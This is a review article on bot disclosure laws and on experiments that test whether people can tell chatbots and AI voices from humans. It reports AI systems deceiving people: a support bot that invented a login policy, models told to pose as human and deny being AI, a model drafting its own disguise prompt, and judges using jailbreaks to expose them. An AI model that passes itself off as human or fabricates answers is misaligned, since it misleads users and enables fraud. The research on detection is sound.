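# Bot Disclosure Laws and People's Ability to Tell AI from Humans in Conversation

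## What disclosure rules are for and how detection is measured

A bot disclosure law requires whoever runs a conversational bot to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This matters most in text chats, emails and telephone calls, where people can't see the other party. In April 2025, for example, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that switching devices logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, an email from "Sam" explained that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a chatbot, and the policy it cited did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users then cancelled subscriptions and complained about transparency, and how a co-founder apologized on Reddit.

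Under a disclosure duty, customers would have known that the false answer came from a chatbot, though the duty would not have prevented or corrected the answer. A customer who knows that chatbots make things up has a reason to look for the policy elsewhere before cancelling.

### What the duty protects

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, list the aims of these rules. People should be able to make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid relying on it too heavily and calibrate their trust in it. The Commission also wants to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale.

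Someone who knows that a bot is answering can choose to withhold personal details, end the conversation or ask for a human, but asking helps only if a human is available. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customer service callers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

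Calibrated trust rises and falls with the reliability of the source. It doesn't always mean trusting machines less, since a machine may be better than a tired clerk at reading out a timetable, though worse at knowing when the company will make an exception. A notice that only identifies the source as a machine gives readers part of the information they need to calibrate their trust, but they also need to know how often that machine is wrong.

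Protecting people from fraud is the hardest goal for a disclosure rule to meet. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen points to people who want to use bots to obtain Social Security numbers, win votes or sell products. People who want Social Security numbers for theft have little reason to disclose their bots. If the rule works against them at all, it does so by giving authorities a violation that is easier to prove than the fraud itself.

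The Commission also bases the duty to disclose on autonomy and human dignity, which justify it even when nobody loses money. On that view, the Cursor customers had a grievance even before they learned that the policy was fictitious.

### Red flags, Duplex and counterfeit people

Calls for machines to disclose that they are machines predate the current generation of chatbots. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reproduces a list of principles for robots, including that their "machine nature should be transparent". The paper aims to make such principles binding, and for autonomous weapons it borrows the Geneva Convention's rule that combatants carry a distinctive sign recognisable at a distance.

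A year later, the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a general law in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). The name refers to Alan Turing, whose 1950 test is whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and to the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Under Walsh's design rule, designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. Under his announcement rule, the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, including one with another AI. A human name or a human-sounding voice would count against a bot under the design rule, even if the bot identified itself. The announcement rule, which the EU has adopted, would allow both as long as the bot identified itself first.

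Walsh tested the idea on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Asked whether it was a computer, Siri replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Walsh conceded that few people were fooled, but he thought the reply set a dangerous precedent for a product on millions of phones. He also conceded that interactive fiction might be better with an AI that pretends to be human and, more controversially, that the same might be true of companionship for the elderly. He acknowledged that the red flag law had restricted cars more than safety required, to the profit of the railways, and that Parliament withdrew it in 1896. Society might likewise repeal a Turing law once AI systems had become ordinary. That last concession assumes that people learn to recognise AI systems as they become familiar with them. The European Commission takes the opposite view, that consumers' general awareness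 that chatbots exist does not imply that they recognise one when they meet it.

In May 2018 Google provided a case much like those Walsh had imagined, a system called Duplex that telephoned hair salons and restaurants to make bookings. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that they made it sound natural by adding "hmm"s and "uh"s and, in some situations, slowing its replies. The hesitations signaled that the system was still processing, as a person's would, but they also removed a cue by which the listener might have noticed the machine. This is a difficulty for any design rule, because the features that make a conversation comfortable often also hide the fact that the speaker is a machine.

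Leviathan and Matias called transparency a key part of a good experience but left its form to later experiments. At Google's developer conference, the audience heard recordings in which the people answering the phone apparently did not know that a machine was calling. Meyer (2018) reported in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the episode "horrifying". Two days after the announcement, Google replied that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot now telephones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls.

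In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* (excerpted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for people "counterfeit people" and called for a ban on both making them and "passing along" those made by others. Using counterfeit money as his model, he wanted watermarks like those that protect banknotes, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled them.

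Dennett's argument differs from the consumer-protection one because he held that counterfeit people would do enormous damage to human trust even if people learned reliable ways to expose them. Forged banknotes harm people who hold real ones, because shopkeepers become suspicious of every note. Similarly, bots that pass as human harm the humans whom others then suspect of being bots. Dennett's larger claim, that counterfeit people could destroy human freedom, is a prediction, but experiments can measure the suspicion if they count humans wrongly judged to be machines as well as machines that pass as human.

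### How researchers measure detection

The simplest measure comes from the three-party Turing test, in which a judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of tests in which the judge picks it as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, so a result near 50% means that judges cannot tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported a win rate of 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 when it was instructed to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture.

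In this design, the judge knows that exactly one of the two parties is a machine. The base rate (the share of all interlocutors who are machines) is therefore one half, and even a judge inclined to believe that everybody is human has to choose between them. In everyday life, a customer writing to "Sam" has only one interlocutor and doesn't know the base rate.

When people judge one conversation partner at a time, researchers need two figures to measure detection. The hit rate is the share of AIs that judges call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of humans that they call AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in online work groups without telling the participants, and afterwards asked them about each teammate. Participants judged 217 of 685 AI teammates to be AI, a hit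 rate of 31.7%, and 245 of 887 human teammates to be AI, a false alarm rate of 27.6%.

Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of these results. Excluding "not sure" answers, participants were right in 54% of their judgements, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. But 56% of the teammates in those judgements were human, so someone who always answered "human" would have been right more often than the participants were.

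The usual remedy is a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula is based on a simple model in which each conversation partner seems machine-like to the judge to some degree, and these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for humans and one for AIs. The judge says "AI" whenever an impression exceeds a threshold. Suspicious judges set a lower threshold than cautious ones, but this doesn't affect d′, which is the distance between the centres of the two curves. For the teammates, d′ is −0.476 − (−0.595), or about 0.12. Yan and colleagues report 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

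Three invented judges show how far accuracy can drift from ability.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy if half are machines | Accuracy if 1 in 20 is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans neither way | 69% | 31% | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Reluctant to say "AI" | 16% | 2% | 1 | 57% | 94% |
| Always says "human" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 95% |

The first two are equally good at telling machines from humans, yet their accuracy differs by 12 points in one setting and by 25 in the other, in opposite directions. The judge with no ability at all comes out on top where machines are rare. (Strictly, z(0) is infinite, so researchers replace a rate of zero with a small number such as 0.01.)

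The criterion c, which is minus one half of the sum of the two z values, measures the leaning. With hits and false alarms defined as above, a positive c means that people are reluctant to say "AI". The teammate figures give a c of about 0.54, partly because the calculation counts "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". Yan and colleagues describe the leaning towards "human" as slight, based on a different index, β, which was 1.065. But β is always close to its neutral value of 1 when d′ is close to zero, so it probably understates the leaning here.

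Studies also define a hit differently. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study of AI voices, a hit is a human voice that the listener calls human. Counting correctly identified humans as hits, instead of correctly identified AI, leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

A negative d′ means that judges perceive a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-4, to pick the human answer out of a pair. It scored a d′ of −1.11 because it associated length with humans, when the longer answers were mostly machine-written.

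A d′ near zero is harder to interpret. The conversation may contain no cues to the speaker's identity, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of encoding, or it may contain cues that the judge does not use, a failure of readout. Training or software might repair a failure of readout, but neither can help if the conversation contains no cues.

### Where detection enters a rule

People's ability to recognise a machine affects whether a disclosure rule applies, whether anyone discovers a breach, and how useful a notice is.

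Some laws apply only if a person could be misled. The EU exempts a system when its artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission interprets this exemption as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and it expects the provider to demonstrate this. A coding assistant open only to professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot cannot if customers may mistake its replies for a human's. Low detection rates therefore widen the duty to disclose, but they do not settle individual cases, because the legal test concerns a hypothetical reasonable person in a particular setting, and the average participant in an experiment may be less observant or more suspicious than that person.

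Complaints depend on someone noticing the bot. Sam was discovered because it invented a policy that users could check against the facts. If it had answered correctly, it might have gone undetected. When people have only their impression of the conversation to go on, the likelihood that a complaint is correct depends largely on the proportion of conversations that involve bots. Suppose that one interlocutor in ten is an undisclosed bot and that customers judge as the participants in Yan and colleagues' study did. In 1,000 conversations, they would suspect about 32 of the 100 bots and about 248 of the 900 humans. Only 11% of their suspicions would be correct, compared with 10% if an authority picked conversations at random.

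A disclosure notice is most useful when people cannot tell a bot from a human. A voice that already sounds like a machine needs no label, but people ordinarily assume a fluent partner is human until something makes them suspicious, so the notice may be their only sign that they are talking to a bot. People who cannot hear the difference also cannot check the notice, so they are no better able to catch a false "AI" label than a missing one. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported that call-centre workers were making telephone calls that Meta attributed to its AI agent.

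## How well people recognise AI in text conversations

How well people recognise an AI in a text chat depends largely on the instructions its operator has given it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with two sets of instructions, in games where a judge chatted with both the AI and a person and had to decide which was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of games with one set and 73% with the other. Jones and Bergen first reported the 73% figure in their 2025 preprint.

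### Choosing between a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being questioned. The judge chatted with a human and an AI at the same time in side-by-side windows, using messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was human and why, and how confident they were. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, so most verdicts were based on very little text. The software delayed each AI reply according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal which party was the AI.

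The minimal instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The fuller version, a persona prompt, also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and two models for the main experiment because they had performed best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. Their results therefore show how well a chatbot can pass as human after its operator has done some trial and error, and an average chatbot may do much worse.

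| AI and instructions | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, all 1,023 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check on whether the judges were paying attention. If they had been picking at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games too. Some of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human thought an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude.

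The 56% for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 averages the results of two groups. Undergraduates could not tell it from a fellow student, while Prolific workers picked it over the real human significantly more often than chance. The undergraduates did better against every AI in the experiment. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because they could test each other on campus slang and lunch spots, but the undergraduates were more accurate with almost every kind of question, so local knowledge is at most part of the reason. They still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in more than two games out of three.

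### What a 73% win rate means

GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games, and judges picked it as the human in 185 of them, a win rate of 73%. They picked the actual human in only 69, where random guesses would have been right in about 127.

The judges had therefore noticed a difference but read it the wrong way round, which makes d′ negative. When a judge compares two parties directly, the formula is

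d′ = √2 × z(share of correct verdicts)

The factor √2 is there because the judge compares two impressions, each with its own random variation. The judges were right in 27% of games, and z(0.27) is about −0.61, so d′ is about −0.86.

Jones and Bergen explain the result by arguing that judges cannot observe humanness directly and can only compare each party with their own idea of how people and AI systems write. A model given the right character can fit the judges' idea of a person better than a real stranger does, especially one who makes no effort to seem typical. The human participants were not given a character, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched the model if they had also been asked to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

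People misled by a persona will trust the machine and doubt the human, which leaves them worse off than people who know they are guessing and can hold back or ask for proof. Each of the 185 wrong verdicts labelled a real person a machine, although the format required judges to give someone that label.

Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 was given the persona instead. It won 59.3% of its games, a borderline statistically significant result, while LLaMa won 55.6% and ELIZA 16.8%. Judges still could not pick out the human when the other player was GPT-5 or LLaMa. The extra time may have helped the persona mislead fewer of them, since LLaMa had won 65% of the shorter games with Prolific workers,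 but with about 150 games at each length, a drop of that size could also be chance. It is also unclear why GPT-5 did less well than GPT-4.5, because neither model played at both lengths.

### Teammates whom nobody had announced

Yan and colleagues studied 786 people who, like most people in ordinary chats, had no warning that a machine might be present. In groups of three, they spent ten minutes discussing a survival exercise, a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or a plot for a film. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents, all under names such as Kevin, Stuart and Bob.

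The researchers had instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes, correct themselves and never reveal that they were artificial. Each agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting a message each time, so that its timing looked as irregular as a person's. It could not post more than three messages in a row.

Afterwards the participants made 1,572 judgements, which gave a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.12. Leaving out the 257 "not sure" answers raises the hit rate from 32% to 38% (217 of 575) and the false alarm rate from 28% to 33% (245 of 740), but d′ is still about 0.12. A person with that sensitivity who compared one human and one AI side by side would choose correctly about 53% of the time.

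The type of task made no reliable difference to how well people recognised AI. Having a human and an AI in the same group, where people could compare them directly, did not help either. People rated AI teammates slightly lower than human ones on humanness (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale) and on trust (5.22 against 5.47). They evidently picked up on some difference, but not enough to tell which teammates were AI.

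Yan and colleagues also calculated a separate d′ for each participant. The values clustered around zero, so the researchers concluded that the average did not hide a minority of skilled detectors. Their data cannot support so firm a conclusion, because each participant judged only two teammates, and many met only humans or only AIs. The experiment could hardly have identified a skilled detector if there was one. The same weakness affects their finding that people with more knowledge of AI did no better.

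The participants had no warning that they might have been talking to an AI until the questionnaire offered "AI" as an answer, which may itself have prompted the suspicion. The false alarm rate therefore measures how often people call a human AI when asked. The share who would have become suspicious on their own could be much smaller.

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, report almost the same detection figures, with a hit rate of 30.8% and a false alarm rate of 27.6%. The two papers almost certainly analyse one experiment with different exclusions, so these figures are not a second confirmation. Both describe 905 Prolific participants, the same tasks, display names and posting schedule, and a pilot in which 15 people gave the agents an average humanness rating of 5.43.

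In the 2025 paper, agents instructed to disagree made group members feel less safe about speaking up. In groups of two humans and one AI, a supportive agent improved the quality of the discussion and a disagreeing one lowered it. These effects remained when the researchers accounted for how well people had detected the AI, so a bot can affect a conversation whether or not anyone spots it.

### Experiments in which people did better

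People did better in 2023, when more than 1.5 million of them played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. According to *Who are you?* (2026), they guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot. They must therefore have recognised human partners at least 68% of the time, which puts d′ at 0.7 or more. Those bots also had personas, with backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, but they ran on older models.

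A small experiment from 2026 also produced a high score. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and AI models into chat rooms of four for three minutes and then asked everyone to name the humans. The 17 people who took part, 13 of them from computing, reached an accuracy of 72.1%. (The AI models, which had to answer the same question, managed 46.9%.)

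The 72.1% figure can't be compared directly with a win rate. Di Maio and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 12.5%, because an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of room-mates, and there are eight possible sets. But guessing is that hard only if all eight sets are equally likely. They also report that half of those whom participants called human really were human, and that participants found 65.8% of the humans. If these two figures and the 72.1% all describe judgements of individual room-mates, someone who called everybody an AI would also score 72.1%. Half of the "human" labels were wrong, so participants wrongly labelled as many AIs "human" as they correctly identified humans. Adding the humans they missed makes their total errors equal to the number of humans, which is also how many errors someone would make by calling everybody an AI.

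On the same assumption, d′ is about 1.1, which means people had a real ability to tell the two apart. This was easier because the AIs in these rooms ran on small, freely available models, posted far more often than the people did and wrote messages more than three times as long as the human average of 5.3 words. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the AIs.

In a contrary result from New Zealand, judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after an average of 14 minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which was first reported in January 2025. The researchers recruited members of the University of Canterbury, seated the judge and the human witness in separate rooms, and set no time limit. For comparison, other participants played Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman,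 and the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games.

Temtsin and colleagues think short time limits may explain why other researchers have seen models pass. They argue that judges under time pressure fall back on simple questions, and that a chatbot can use up a short game with long replies. Their own data offer little support for this, since game length did not predict whether the verdict was right, and the few games that ended within five minutes also ended correctly. But there was only one wrong verdict against the computer, so there were almost no errors for game length to explain.

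A test with far longer games had a different result. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) let 36 judges in Finland question a human and GPT-5.2 for as long as they liked, which took between 30 and 100 minutes. The judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

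Seventeen out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 67%, so Finnish judges may have a modest ability that the experiment missed. It is not compatible with an accuracy close to the 97% in New Zealand. GPT-5.2 had an advantage that a bot outside the laboratory would lack, because the software gave it the length of the human's answer so that it could write about as much. Segersven and Henttonen do not know how much this helped.

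### Why the results differ

Converting the results to d′ puts them roughly on one scale. The percentages below exclude undecided answers, and chance is exactly 50% only in the three-party tests.

| Experiment | AI and instructions | Time | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | Up to 5 minutes | 27.2% | −0.9 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 40.7% | −0.3 |
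| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2, persona | 30 to 100 minutes | 51.5% | 0.1 |
| Yan and colleagues | Undisclosed agents, casual style | 10 minutes | 54.1% | 0.1 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, minimal | Up to 5 minutes | 64.5% | 0.5 |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | Up to 5 minutes | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Small open models | 3 minutes | 72.1% | 1.1 |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | No limit, average 14 minutes | 97.3% | 2.7 |

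Time does not sort these experiments. People did well in three minutes and in 14, and badly in five and in more than 30.

The studies' results correspond much more closely to the instructions given to the models. The New Zealand prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student, but to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and rarely ask questions back. It also asked for frequent grammatical errors, despite the formal language. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt asked for slang. Their experiment is the best evidence that instructions matter because it changed only the instructions. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18.

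The choice of model matters too, though less in the available comparisons. With the same persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was 17 percentage points higher than LLaMa's, and with the same minimal instructions it was 15 points higher than GPT-4o's. But Jones and Bergen cite an earlier test in which judges talked to one party at a time and took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. That format is easier for a machine because the judge has no human to compare it with, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between that 77% and the 21% GPT-4o won with minimal instructions.

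Temtsin and colleagues object that such personas make the test easier to pass. The one in that earlier test described someone young and sassy who knew little and was bad at maths. They compare it to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, because judges may forgive a child's gaps and mistakes. The organisers of a 2014 event announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test. The objection is a good one if the test is treated as a measure of intelligence. It is weaker if the concern is deception, since a fraudster can also choose an undemanding character. A bot posing as a bank's mortgage adviser has less freedom, because it can't plead ignorance and write in slang. None of these experiments tested a character of that kind.

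An operator who wants a chatbot to pass as human now needs less skill to do it, because a model can write the persona. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen remarks that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what appearing human would take. Segersven and Henttonen later described their experiment to the model, asked it for a suitable prompt, and used what it wrote. The prompt told the model to use short replies, small hesitations, everyday expressions and some inconsistency. It also told the model to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly validation, and to say it was human if anyone asked.

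Warning people that they may be talking to an AI probably helps less than one might hope. Yan and colleagues gave their participants no warning and Jones and Bergen gave their judges the clearest possible one, yet neither group could identify an AI with a casual persona. Nobody has yet run the same conversations with and without a warning. A warning should make people more likely to say "AI", which would increase both hits and false alarms. It would raise d′ only if it also led people to ask better questions.

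Differences between judges explain little of the pattern so far. In Jones and Bergen's studies, none of knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use or age consistently predicted accuracy. The New Zealand judges did best of all, although the researchers had deliberately excluded people in computer science and philosophy. None of the judges in these experiments received training, so people might still be able to learn to do better. Jones and Bergen gave their judges no feedback between rounds, and they list expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback as future work. Any training would also have to work on models that have appeared since May 2026, when GPT-5.2, the newest model in these experiments, took part.

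### The cues people rely on

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test games, most judges chatted as they would with a stranger. They made small talk about the other party's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style (27%), such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23%), though many had only a gut feeling.

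These habits are poorly suited to exposing language models. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models were trained on a vast amount of writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Among the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, the most reliable were how the other party handled questions and whether it lacked knowledge that any AI would have. These are all correlations, and few judges tried a jailbreak. Those who did may simply have been better at spotting AI.

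Segersven and Henttonen show in more detail how a cue can mislead. They recorded a verdict and a reason after each of 178 questions. They scored each kind of reason by subtracting wrong verdicts from correct ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts, so zero means chance. Reasons about the party's personal life and feelings scored 0.14, and reasons about the known abilities of AI scored 0.29, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. Reasons about language scored −0.35. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human in 23 cases. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

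In one exchange the judge asked what advice each party would give to their ten-year-old self. One answer, written in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing, was not to worry so much about what others think. The other was more tidily written, and its advice was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first answer because of its style, though its advice was generic and the Bitcoin tip sounds like a specific person's regret.

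Until recently, the judge's method would have been sound. Sociologists have used the same game for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and language has consistently been the best cue for catching human impostors, who make mistakes in the local way of speaking. GPT-5.2 did not make these mistakes, so judges can still use language to distinguish a Finn from a foreigner, but no longer from a machine. In some fields, content may remain a useful cue for longer. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

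Yan and colleagues found a similar reversal in English. Participants were less likely to suspect teammates with a conversational style, although this was one of the strongest signs of an AI. They were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but in groups of two humans and one AI, reply speed did not reliably distinguish the AI from the humans. The AI agents also used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "but"), a difference that readers are unlikely to notice. Software that used such features identified the AI in 95% of the groups that mixed humans and AI.

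Better advice about cues might help people for a while, but researchers can use the same published cues to make models sound more human. *HAL* (2026) extracts the characteristics that distinguish human from machine conversations in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, with the aim of making models more human-like.

### The bots people catch and the bots they miss

People often recognise the AI assistants they use at work, which have a familiar manner, with balanced paragraphs, lists and a good deal of encouragement, and will say what they are if asked. Many would therefore be surprised to learn that they cannot recognise an AI that has been told to pass as human. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without any instructions would fail the Turing test simply because it would admit to being an AI. Their judges asked directly whether they were talking to an AI in 19% of games. This question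 works well with an assistant that nobody has told to lie, but is almost useless with one that has been told to. The prompts in New Zealand and Finland both told the model to deny being an AI, and Yan and colleagues' agents had instructions to keep posing as human when questioned.

People's idea of how AI writes is skewed by selection, because they form it from the bots they recognise, and those are mostly the ones that don't try to hide. When a disguised bot fools them, they usually never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake. Suppose that 90 of every 100 bots a person meets are ordinary assistants, which the person recognises 95% of the time, and that the other ten have instructions to pass as human, which the person recognises 32% of the time. That person catches about 89 of the 100 and could reasonably feel like a good judge. But about seven of the 11 they miss are disguised,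 even though disguised bots are only a tenth of the total.

The experiments have the opposite bias. They tested whether a machine could pass as human, so the researchers told it to try, and Jones and Bergen chose the best of several disguises. A d′ near zero describes how well people detect bots like these and doesn't show how often they miss bots in general.

Many chatbots fall somewhere between an open assistant and a deliberate impostor, and none of these experiments tested them. Cursor's "Sam" had a human name and wrote in the somewhat formal manner of a support agent. A company might also give its chatbot a first name and a friendly tone without telling it to claim to be human. Customers would presumably recognise such a bot less often than a plain assistant but more often than GPT-4.5 playing a slangy teenager, and a direct question might settle the matter. These bots are important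 for disclosure laws because their operators are identifiable businesses, but nobody has measured how often customers mistake them for humans.

According to UC San Diego, Jones concludes that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. This is a reasonable warning against misplaced trust, but being more suspicious does not make people better at telling AI from humans. If the participants in Yan and colleagues' groups had been suspicious enough to catch 60% of the AI agents, they would also have mistaken about 55% of the humans for AI, given their d′ of 0.12.

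## How well people recognise AI voices

Speech gives people cues that text lacks, such as intonation, breathing and the length of pauses. Listeners use these cues to recognise many AI voices, but they judge cloned voices, which copy a particular person's voice, to be human about as often as real ones. Most of the evidence comes from recordings, where listeners can judge only the sound. A bot on the telephone also has to understand the other person and reply in time, and researchers have hardly tested how well people recognise one while talking to it.

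### Recorded clips

The largest experiment, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), was an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether clips were real or fake. Players heard one clip at a time and learned the answer after each guess. Half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 138 systems. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller and Pizzi, 2021) used the same game with 472 people and fakes from 13 systems.

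Players' accuracy on fake clips barely changed between the two games, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They called 36% of real recordings fake in the second game, up from 27% in the first. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more sceptical of all speech.

Their figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. These players judged 36% of real clips to be fake and caught 71% of the fakes. Players with the sensitivity of 2021 who misjudged as many real clips would have caught about 80%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players had also become worse at telling real clips from fakes.

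Better fakes probably explain the fall. Players caught 75.4% of the clips from an older type of speech generator but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells one of these services.) The real clips had also changed, because two of the three collections they came from appeared after the first game. Part of the fall may therefore be due to real recordings that sounded stranger.

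Results from a quiz that uses older clips suggest that AI voices have changed more than people's ability to recognise them. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) uses three- to five-second clips from the 2019 collection that supplied the fakes for the first game. By July 2026, the average score across 1,681 responses was 69.8%, close to the 72.8% that players of the first game scored in 2021. The comparison is loose because the quiz includes some telephone-quality clips and gives no answers until the end.

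Practice helped a little in Müller and Choong's game. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and they stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up sooner. Software that judged the same clips was right 94.5% of the time, so the clips contained cues that people failed to use.

### Cloned voices

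Voice clones are much harder to recognise than other AI voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* describes experiments from October 2024 using recordings of 40 people. The researchers used a commercial tool to clone each voice from about four minutes of speech. They also generated 40 generic AI voices that matched the speakers in sex and accent but copied nobody. Fifty British listeners judged the real voices mixed with the generic ones, and another 50 judged the same real voices mixed with the clones. Each voice read one sentence.

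In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, one group of listeners called 41% of the generic voices human, compared with 81% of the real ones. A second group called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. Their average d′ was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. A third group of 50 heard all three kinds together and called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. The paper also reports a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the third group, which must be a mistake or an unusual calculation, since that group's percentages imply about 0.9.

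The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, including the human ones. Listeners might do better with speech that keeps them. Unlike a generic AI voice, a clone can also mislead listeners about who is speaking, because it sounds like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants judged a clone and the original voice to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

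Later results with other synthetic speech are no more encouraging. In a study from December 2025, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), most listeners misjudged all five entirely synthetic utterances. They recognised eight of the ten partly synthetic ones, perhaps because they could compare the synthetic part with the real part.

A voice also doesn't have to pass as human to be trusted. Listeners in the generic-voice experiment rated the AI voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) before they knew that any of the voices were artificial. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports a blind test in which 1,326 radio listeners gave AI and human voiceovers nearly the same scores, and reacted differently only once they learned the source.

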